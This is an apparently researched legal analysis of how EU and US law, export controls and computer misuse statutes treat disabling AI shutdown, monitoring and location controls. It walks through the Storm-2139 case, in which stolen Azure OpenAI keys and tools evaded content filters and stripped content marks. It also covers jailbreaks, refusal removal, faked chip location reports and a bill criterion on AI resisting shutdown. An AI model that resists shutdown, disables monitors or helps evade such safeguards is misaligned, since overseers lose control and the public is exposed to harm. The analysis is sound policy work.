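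The Act does require that people overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Businesses using these systems must follow the provider's instructions, so an employer that disabled the stop button on its hiring software would probably be in breach itself, with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. This is the closest any of these laws comes to punishing tampering with a shutdown capability. The requirement isn't yet in force, because the Digital Omnibus, this year's package of amendments, postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027. It also applies to systems used for purposes such as sorting CVs, rather than to the most powerful models as such.

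### When a modifier becomes the provider

EU law also treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including distributors, importers and other third parties, as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't foresee it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Disabling the stop button would probably qualify. The employer in the example would then have to meet the requirements for the whole system, including documentation and a new assessment, and the original provider would no longer be responsible for that version.

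Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. People who modify a model often can't find out how much computing power the original took. They can then use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

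Few modifications come near this threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times the 10²¹ operations that an individual might use to retrain the model in a fairly large project. The guidelines treat the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in an unusual case. But computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects a model's safety, because a person can remove a model's refusals without using much of it. The test makes more sense for deciding who should write the technical documentation, because a company that barely changed a model has little to document.

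If the customer were in the EU, the reseller in the hypothetical case, who removes a model's shutdown capability and content marks and sells the result, would therefore probably not be the provider of the *model*. It might well be the provider of a *system*, because that term includes anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name. The reseller would then have to add machine-readable marks and could be fined for leaving them out. It would not be fined for removing the shutdown capability unless the product was high-risk.

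### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) brought forward in July 2026. It would turn California's approach into federal law and add an emergency power with criminal penalties.

Its ordinary duties would apply mainly to "large" developers, those that over the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The low revenue threshold would include a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much. These developers would have to publish and comply with a framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

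As in California, disabling a safeguard would be a breach only if the company's framework included it. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to leave safeguards out. An intruder's change to a model's weights would also be a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt.

The criminal penalties are in the part on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, ending sooner if the department decided a hearing request early or issued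 a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

Anyone who violated an order that bound them could owe up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully, which in American criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, could get up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anyone who wilfully directed, induced or procured a violation would face the same punishment.

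This could in practice become a tampering offence, because the Secretary could define a restriction by reference to "specified safeguards". For example, an order might allow a company to run a model only while a monitoring system was on. An engineer who knew about the order and turned the monitor off could go to prison. Without an order, the same engineer would commit no crime under the bill, and the company would at most owe a civil penalty.

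The bill would cover modified copies unusually broadly. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would apply to any version of the model that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and modified them alone probably isn't acting in concert with anyone, so the order might not bind that person even though it covers their model.

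A defendant would also have trouble challenging the order itself. Until a final order replaced it, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and a defendant in an enforcement case could not contest the validity of a final order. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but a defendant facing ten years in prison would argue that it is unfair to convict someone of disobeying an order without letting them claim the order was illegal. The government might seek civil penalties to avoid that argument.

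The FRONTIER Act might conflict with the Kill Switch Act because it would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a developer's model over imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems to respond to events in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the wrong department had issued it. Homeland Security would presumably reply that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, not to an imminent risk.

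### Bills that would imprison people

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish anyone who violated or tried to circumvent these prohibitions. The maximum sentence would be 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, which compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

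Bernie Sanders' superintelligence bill would punish people for having a prohibited system rather than for tampering with its controls. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion piece, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down among the bill's criteria. Removing a shutdown mechanism might therefore create a prohibited system, depending on whether lacking an off switch counts as an ability to resist shutdown.

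Reason also objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. Another of the six characteristics is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that current models can do this. The objection is strong, and it matters more because the criminal penalties extend to recklessness. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they would apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals", and that intellectual property and assets linked to a violation could be forfeited. A hobbyist with a downloaded model could in theory be at risk, whereas the Kill Switch Act would not apply to that person. The bill is still in committee.

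The proposal closest to a true tampering crime, Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, doesn't yet have a public text. Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary in September, and in mid-November Crowell & Moring still described the act as a bill he planned to introduce. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) explains that it would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and on people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

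Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes CNBC wording in which "knowingly" applies only to deploying an unauthorised system. An engineer who switches off logging for an hour to repair a server shouldn't face charges, so the final text will presumably need a mental-state requirement for disabling controls and an exception for authorised maintenance. The summary also mentions only company staff, so the new crime might not cover a hacker who disabled a kill switch.

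Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a framework in July 2026 that includes a SAFE AI Act. The act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. Limiting the ban to software meant for that purpose would probably exempt general-purpose software, but courts would have to decide what a programmer intended.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, relies on financial penalties alone. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation, so a court couldn't reduce it to a token sum. The penalty applies to deploying a system without complying with the programme, so it doesn't seem to cover someone who later disables a safeguard on a compliant system.

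Prison terms are unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president. In September he said that technology companies would police each other, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

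The FRONTIER Act may have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Even the original would leave states free to apply their criminal law to people who use AI systems, so a state could make it a crime for a user to remove a safeguard, which SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't do.

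## What does export control law do about tampering with AI chips?

Someone who smuggles an advanced AI chip from the United States to China can face up to 20 years in prison. Tampering with a chip's location check isn't a separate crime, partly because no US statute yet requires the check. The Chip Security Act would require one, but the only thing it specifically requires in response to tampering is a report to the government. Any punishment would come under the Export Control Reform Act, which bans evasion, false statements to officials and dealing in illegally exported goods.

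### The Chip Security Act

Under US export controls, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to certain countries. Once the chips have left, the bureau has few ways to check whether they stayed at the approved address.

The Chip Security Act, as Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported advanced chip. Licence holders would have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tampered or tried to tamper with it.

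The June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives is looser. The department would have a year instead of 180 days and would first study which mechanisms are feasible. It could choose audits, attestations or location pings, and vary them by region and company. It could also waive the requirements if they put American chips at too great a disadvantage against foreign ones.

The House text also weakens the reporting duty. The department's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, including when there is evidence of tampering. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required the rule to include that duty. The June text also doesn't limit the duty to licence holders, and leaves the department to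 clarify who must report.

Failure to confirm a chip's location is weak evidence of tampering. To check the location, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. But a reply could be slow because the chip is distant or the network is congested, and there could be no reply because someone has unplugged the machine. The House text therefore directs the department to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due.

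Congress will probably pass the Act this month as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On 4 December, Bloomberg's Eastland reported that the measure had changed little in the final negotiations and that the full package could come out within days. Until it does, the public won't know whether the tampering report is mandatory or optional. If the one-year deadline survives, the location requirement should apply by December 2027. Rehman calculates that any stronger mechanisms might take about four years.

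### How the older law reaches the tamperer

Violating the Chip Security Act, or a rule under it, would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, but the House text doesn't specify who must keep the mechanism working after the sale. The department could write a rule forbidding customers to disable the mechanism, which would make disabling it a violation in itself. Without such a rule, the government would have to rely on the general prohibitions in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls.

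The most useful of these is a ban on any action taken "with intent to evade" the export rules. It clearly covers someone who fakes a chip's location to hide a shipment to China. It is harder to apply to a data centre in Germany that keeps its chips where they belong but turns off the location check because the check keeps crashing the servers. Prosecutors could argue that the data centre meant to evade the location rule itself, but they would have to prove that intent.

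The statute also forbids buying, selling, storing, transporting, using or servicing an exported item if the person knows that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. This covers people who never touch the location check, such as a warehouse owner who stores smuggled chips or a technician who maintains them. Someone who buys chips with a disabled check might also be liable, but only if they knew the chips had been part of a violation.

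Making a false statement to the government is also a violation, even when it is made "indirectly through any other person". Someone whose fake signal led a chip maker to file a wrong location report might be liable even without contacting BIS.

Supplying tools could count as aiding or inducing a violation. A programmer who writes location-faking software for a particular smuggler would risk serious penalties. It would be harder to punish a programmer who publishes the same software for free and never hears from the smuggler, because aiding normally requires some knowledge of the violation.

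A reporting duty would be a substantial change, because reporting other people's violations is mostly voluntary now. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, anyone who learns of an export violation "may" notify the bureau. But people who have made statements to BIS must already correct them at once if the facts change. For example, a licence holder who told BIS that 500 chips would stay in Singapore must tell the bureau if they leave. The new rule could also cover tampering with chips that haven't moved, and people who never made a statement.

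Failing to file a required report is itself a violation. A distributor who fails to report a disabled check could therefore be easier to penalise than the person who disabled it, because the government would only need to show that the distributor had the information and didn't send it.

### The maximum penalties

A person who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act can get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same maximums apply to attempts, conspiracies, and aiding someone else's crime. A convicted person also forfeits property used in the violation, the proceeds, and the goods. BIS can then bar the person from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to related companies and individuals.

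The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute originally set the dollar figure at $300,000, and the current figure appears in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). It didn't rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the statistics bureau from producing the October 2025 inflation figure that the formula needs, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2026).

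For any transaction worth more than about $187,000, the maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value. It therefore grows with the size of the deal, whereas California's penalty for missing content marks is $5,000 a day for companies of any size. The government can impose the export control penalty without proving that the violation was wilful, though evasion still requires intent, and dealing in illegally exported goods still requires knowledge.

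BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a person or company off from American goods and technology covered by export controls. Anyone who supplies them in breach of the order also commits a violation. A foreign data centre might ignore a US fine, but it would find it hard to replace its supply of American chips. BIS can issue a temporary order before a case ends to prevent an imminent violation.

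When setting penalties, BIS counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against the company. Disclosure doesn't rule out criminal prosecution, so a company takes some risk by reporting that an employee disabled location checks on purpose.

### Smuggling cases

The Justice Department already uses these laws against chip smugglers. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* appears to describe the same case, citing a statement from the House committee on China that the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle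 billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

Some of the conduct prosecutors alleged that month resembles tampering with a required control. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants accused of staging dummy servers in a warehouse and moving labels from one machine to another. If the Act were in force and Commerce had chosen on-site audits for those chips, staging a warehouse would be a way to defeat the required control. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which doesn't guarantee surprise visits, and an owner who knows the date has time to prepare.

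On 25 March the department announced a separate case accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, so the total probably includes the servers that hold them. If the whole plot counted as one transaction, the civil maximum would be $340 million. The statute's criminal fine of $1 million per violation would be less than 1% of the $170 million, though a general federal sentencing law can raise a fine to twice the gain from a crime. For an individual, the prison term and the loss of the goods would probably matter more than the fine.

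These are accusations, and the 20-year maximum is a poor guide to the sentence a court would impose. But the cases do show that prosecutors can bring charges without a tampering offence. Prosecutors usually lack early information about where the chips went, which the Chip Security Act is meant to provide.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A location check doesn't help if the chip stays where it should and someone in China uses it over the internet. Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but many rented time on those chips in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia.

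The Commerce Department's rule targeting remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, its announcement also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

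The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation the chips can do. That equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing one customer's work among several buildings.

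The duty continues after the sale. A data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company needs permission for the change. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Deliberate ignorance is a much weaker defence for suppliers, because they have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, they also have to resolve that warning sign before going ahead.

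It is less clear whether the department had the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A foreign data centre facing a penalty would surely raise both facts.

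The bureau also says its 2023 rules already banned the practice, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If so, companies that rented chips to Chinese customers over the past three years may have been breaking the law. Criminal charges for that period would be hard to win, because a company that followed the bureau's published advice could hardly have broken the law wilfully. Civil penalties are a greater risk because they don't always require proof of intent, though a court might find it unfair to penalise a company for following official guidance.

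### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Export controls can also restrict access to AI models. The Commerce Department's June order limiting foreign users' access led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, including American users, whom the order allowed to use them.

The focus on nationality has a precedent in American export rules, which have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

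Large penalties probably explain why a company would go further than an order requires. If each foreign user counted as a separate violation, a thousand of them could cost a company about $374 million, even if it had tried to keep them out. Withdrawing a model for a few weeks may be cheaper than risking that. The November rule on remote access is easier to comply with because it has a threshold and generally requires knowledge, so a data centre doesn't have to turn away every customer it is unsure about.

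If Anthropic had introduced a nationality check instead, the ban on evasion would probably have applied to any user who lied to pass it, even a student in Canada who wanted help with an essay. The statute sets the same maximum penalty for that student as for a professional smuggler, though prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the student.

### Does a location check make every chip less secure?

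The strongest objection to the Chip Security Act is that a mandatory check might make chips easier to attack. A ping-based check needs software that contacts an outside server, and a flaw in that software could affect every chip that uses it, including those in hospitals and banks abroad. Customers might also suspect that the US government could use the software for other purposes, and buy from someone else.

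The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies abroad to adopt its own software, which can track chips for government audits. This makes the company's doubts harder to take seriously.

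Supporters can also point out that the House text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, a physical change to the hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The department could avoid new software by using audits or attestations. The benefits could also be considerable. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that large-scale smuggling weakens export controls and that location data would help regulators find smuggled chips.

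The clause addresses the fear of a kill switch better than the fear of an ordinary bug, but even against a kill switch it offers less protection than it seems to. It only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require such features. It doesn't forbid them, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

The security problem also affects who deserves a penalty. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt turns off the location software after learning that it has a serious flaw. The House text allows a reasonable time for repairs before a report is due, but it does not exempt someone who disables a check to protect their own systems. Whether the data centre has committed a violation would depend on how the Commerce Department writes the rule.

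## Does computer misuse law reach someone who bypasses an AI control?

Computer misuse law can punish someone who breaks into an AI company's servers to disable or bypass a control. It probably doesn't reach a paying customer who words a request to get past a hosted model's safeguards, and it hardly ever reaches someone who alters a model on their own computer. These laws protect a computer's owner from other people, whereas a legally required control often restricts the owner.

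Computer misuse laws cover many people whom the AI statutes leave out. An AI law may bind only companies above a certain revenue, but the hacking offences apply to anyone, and prosecutors don't have to show that any law required the control.

### The American offences

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, protects almost every computer connected to the internet. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to cause harm.

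The Act punishes damage more severely. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so it seems to cover disabling a safeguard on someone else's server. The most serious damage offence is sending a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation, and a person can commit it on a computer they are allowed to use. Michael Thomas, an IT manager, deleted his employer's files and backups before he resigned, and argued that his job authorised him to delete files. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his job didn't authorise that damage.

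The AI Kill Switch Act would impose no penalty on an engineer who sabotages a company's shutdown mechanism, but the CFAA probably would. If the sabotage cost the company at least $5,000 or threatened public safety, the engineer could get ten years in prison. But if the chief executive ordered the sabotage, the company would have authorised the damage, so there would be no CFAA offence and the only sanction would be the bill's civil penalty against the company.

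Victims can also sue. In *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the law firm Cooley lists five elements of a civil claim based on the access offence: the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information, did so from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A company can usually reach $5,000 by counting the hours its staff spent investigating.

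### British law and the Budapest Convention

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not succeed, so someone who tries a stolen password and fails has still committed the full offence.

Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. The courts have read "unauthorised" fairly broadly. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded a former employer with millions of emails. The High Court held that a company that accepts email consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. On that reasoning, someone who sends false location reports to a chip maker's verification server might commit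 the offence, because the reports make the server's data unreliable. A defendant could argue that giving a computer false information does not impair it.

Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The person must know that the act is unauthorised and intend the damage or be reckless about it. Because creating a significant risk is enough, an intruder who disabled the monitoring of a powerful model could be guilty even if no one had been hurt.

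Under section 3A, it is an offence to make or supply a tool intending that someone will use it to commit one of the other three offences, or to supply it believing that someone is likely to. This is the British offence that Edwards thought would be hard to prove against Guillaume Meyer, whose tool removes watermarks from Claude's text. A more basic difficulty is that a user who removes a watermark from text on their own laptop doesn't commit any of those three offences, so the tool isn't meant for use in one.

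The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to have broadly similar offences. Article 2 covers intentional access to a computer system "without right", and Articles 4 and 5 cover interference with data and serious hindrance of a system. Article 6 covers making or distributing devices, including software, designed primarily to commit these offences, and exempts tools made for authorised testing. Countries may narrow some of these duties, and the United States reserved the right not to apply parts of Article 6 to tools designed for interfering with data or systems. The CFAA bans trafficking in passwords but has no general ban on hacking tools, so an American case against a toolmaker usually has to rely on another statute or on proof that the toolmaker helped with a particular crime.

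The table gives the maximum prison terms for a first conviction.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, CFAA | Obtaining information through unauthorised access | 1 year; 5 years if done for gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| US, CFAA | Unauthorised access to commit fraud | 5 years |
| US, CFAA | Intentionally causing damage without authorisation | 1 year; 10 years for listed harms such as a $5,000 loss; 20 years for serious injury; life for death |
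| US, CFAA | Unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage | 1 year; 5 years for listed harms |
| US, CFAA | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | 1 year |
| US, CFAA | Trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud | 1 year |
| UK, section 1 | Unauthorised access | 2 years |
| UK, section 3 | Unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer, or reckless about it | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Unauthorised acts causing or risking serious damage | 14 years; life where the risk is to life, health or national security |
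| UK, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for these offences | 2 years |
| Budapest Convention, articles 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Illegal access, data interference, system interference, misuse of devices | Set by each country, which must make prison available |

### Van Buren and the closed folder

Most people who evade an AI safeguard have an account and are allowed to use the service. Whether they commit a crime in the United States depends mainly on the meaning of "exceeds authorized access," a phrase the Supreme Court interpreted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

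Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a number plate in a police database for about $5,000. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work, and prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his access by using it for a corrupt purpose. The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the ruling means that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, folders or databases, but not by taking information they are allowed to see, even if their reason is improper.

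Employers commonly forbid personal use of work computers, so the majority worried that if a forbidden purpose were enough to break the law, millions of people who read the news at work would be criminals.

An AI safeguard doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose a paying user gets a hosted model to give instructions it is supposed to withhold. A prosecutor could argue that the refusal is a closed gate and the user got past it. The user could answer that any account holder may send the model requests, and that the safeguard limits what the model will write and doesn't divide the computer into open and closed parts. The user could add that the answer wasn't stored anywhere until the model wrote it. The user seems to have the better argument. American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which resolves real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

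The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the user had changed a setting. Microsoft lets only approved customers take full control of the content filters on its hosted OpenAI models. A customer who took that control without approval would be altering something off limits, much like opening a locked folder. So the CFAA probably treats tampering with a hosted safeguard more harshly than evading it, even if the model produces the same text.

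The Court didn't decide whether a limit on access must be technical or can be set by contract. If a contract is enough, an AI company's terms of use might turn many ordinary jailbreaks (requests worded to defeat a safeguard) into federal crimes. Later decisions have mostly rejected that reading. Ropes & Gray conclude that the Act best protects data behind barriers such as a login, and that companies have to rely mainly on contracts and technical measures to protect anything a logged-in user can reach.

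### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

The best-known hacking case about AI safeguards was a civil suit that Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. Microsoft accused ten unnamed people of selling access to its AI services, along with tools to get past the safeguards.

The service, Azure OpenAI, lets business customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through Microsoft's cloud. Each customer has an API key, a secret code that identifies its account to the server. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants used keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to make thousands of harmful images between July and September 2024, some of them sexual images of celebrities. Those customers paid for the usage.

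Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the pictures. One program gave users a simple interface, tried to prevent the service from rewriting their requests, and reported when a filter had rejected a request. Another passed the requests to Microsoft's servers. The system could also replace an image's original metadata, including the content mark Microsoft had added.

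Microsoft's amended complaint names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Other defendants, still unnamed, seem to be in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

Microsoft made seven claims. It accused most of the defendants of violating the CFAA through unauthorised access that caused damage and loss. Two claims under section 1201 of US copyright law concerned bypassing technical locks and supplying tools to do so. Microsoft also alleged false use of its trademark, racketeering, trespass to its computers and interference with its customers' contracts.

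Microsoft bases its CFAA claim on the stolen keys. It alleges that the service isn't open to the public and that users must identify themselves as licensed customers, and it doesn't mention the content filters there. It relies on the filters in a copyright claim instead. Microsoft's lawyers seem not to have wanted the hacking claim to depend on whether a safety filter counts as a barrier to access.

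The same choice explains why the suit includes three users who apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. The CFAA treats them the same as the users who made sexual images of celebrities, because liability depends on how they got in. Ricky Yuen, the defendant in Hong Kong, is not named in the CFAA claim. Microsoft says he adapted one of the tools to work with Google's cloud service, so he may never have accessed a Microsoft computer. Microsoft could accuse him of trafficking under copyright law and of racketeering, but the CFAA has no offence for writing the tool.

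Microsoft also asked for punitive damages under the CFAA, which it probably can't get. The Act limits victims to economic damages when the only qualifying harm is a $5,000 loss, and the complaint relies on that loss. The racketeering claim would triple Microsoft's damages, and the copyright claims carry fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts of bypassing, so the fixed damages would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million for that number of acts.

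The court moved quickly at first, issuing a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, members of the group began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

The outcome is much less clear. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police. Its later list of past operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, gives the seizure of domains as the result and mentions no judgment, damages or arrests. The same list reports that in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced the sellers of a phishing kit called Fake ONNX, a case from the month before this one, to two or three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. If the Virginia court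 has entered a final judgment against Storm-2139, Microsoft has given it little publicity.

Any judgment would most likely be a default judgment, which a court can enter when defendants don't respond. The same court granted one, with a permanent injunction, in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a case against a hacking group that Microsoft links to North Korea. A default judgment lets a company keep the domains it has seized. But because no one argues the defendants' side, it would be weak evidence of whether the claims would succeed against a defendant with a lawyer.

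### If the users had paid

Most of Microsoft's case would disappear if the same people had opened and paid for accounts in their own names and used the same software to get past the filters.

The CFAA claim would probably fail as written. Microsoft chose an offence that covers access without authorisation but not exceeding authorised access, and a paying customer is authorised. Microsoft could instead plead the offence of obtaining information, but it would have to persuade a court that getting past a filter is like opening an off-limits folder. Its claim would be stronger if it had closed the account and the customer had come back under another name.

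Using a false identity might also be enough for CFAA liability. internetcases, a law blog, describes a May 2026 suit against four unnamed people over Microsoft's code-signing service, which certifies that software is genuine. Two of them had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts and sold the certificates to criminals. Microsoft sued under the CFAA and other laws and got a preliminary injunction, although nobody had stolen an existing customer's key. The injunction doesn't settle whether the CFAA claim was sound, and lying about one's identity is still very different from giving a real name and then evading a filter.

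The racketeering claim depends on wire fraud and access device fraud, and Microsoft based both on the stolen keys. The claim for interfering with customers' contracts would also fail, at least in its present form, because nobody would have drained another customer's account. Trespass would be difficult to show against someone using computing time they had bought.

The trademark claim might survive, but it is odd. Microsoft objects that the harmful images carried its name in their metadata, which could make people think it approved of them. But the metadata was accurate, since Microsoft's service did make the images. A defendant who had removed the content mark would be in a better position on this claim than one who had left it in, whereas a law on required controls would be meant to discourage removing it.

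Some of the copyright claims do not depend on theft, but a court would have to decide whether a safety filter controls access to a copyrighted work.

Microsoft would also gain a claim for breach of contract, which it couldn't easily make against thieves. Its customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations, and its code of conduct forbids using the service to remove marks that show AI made something. The usual sanction is modest. Microsoft normally warns a customer, gives them a chance to explain, and then may suspend or end their access. A toolmaker who had never been a customer wouldn't be bound by the agreement, although Microsoft could try to argue that the toolmaker had induced customers to break it.

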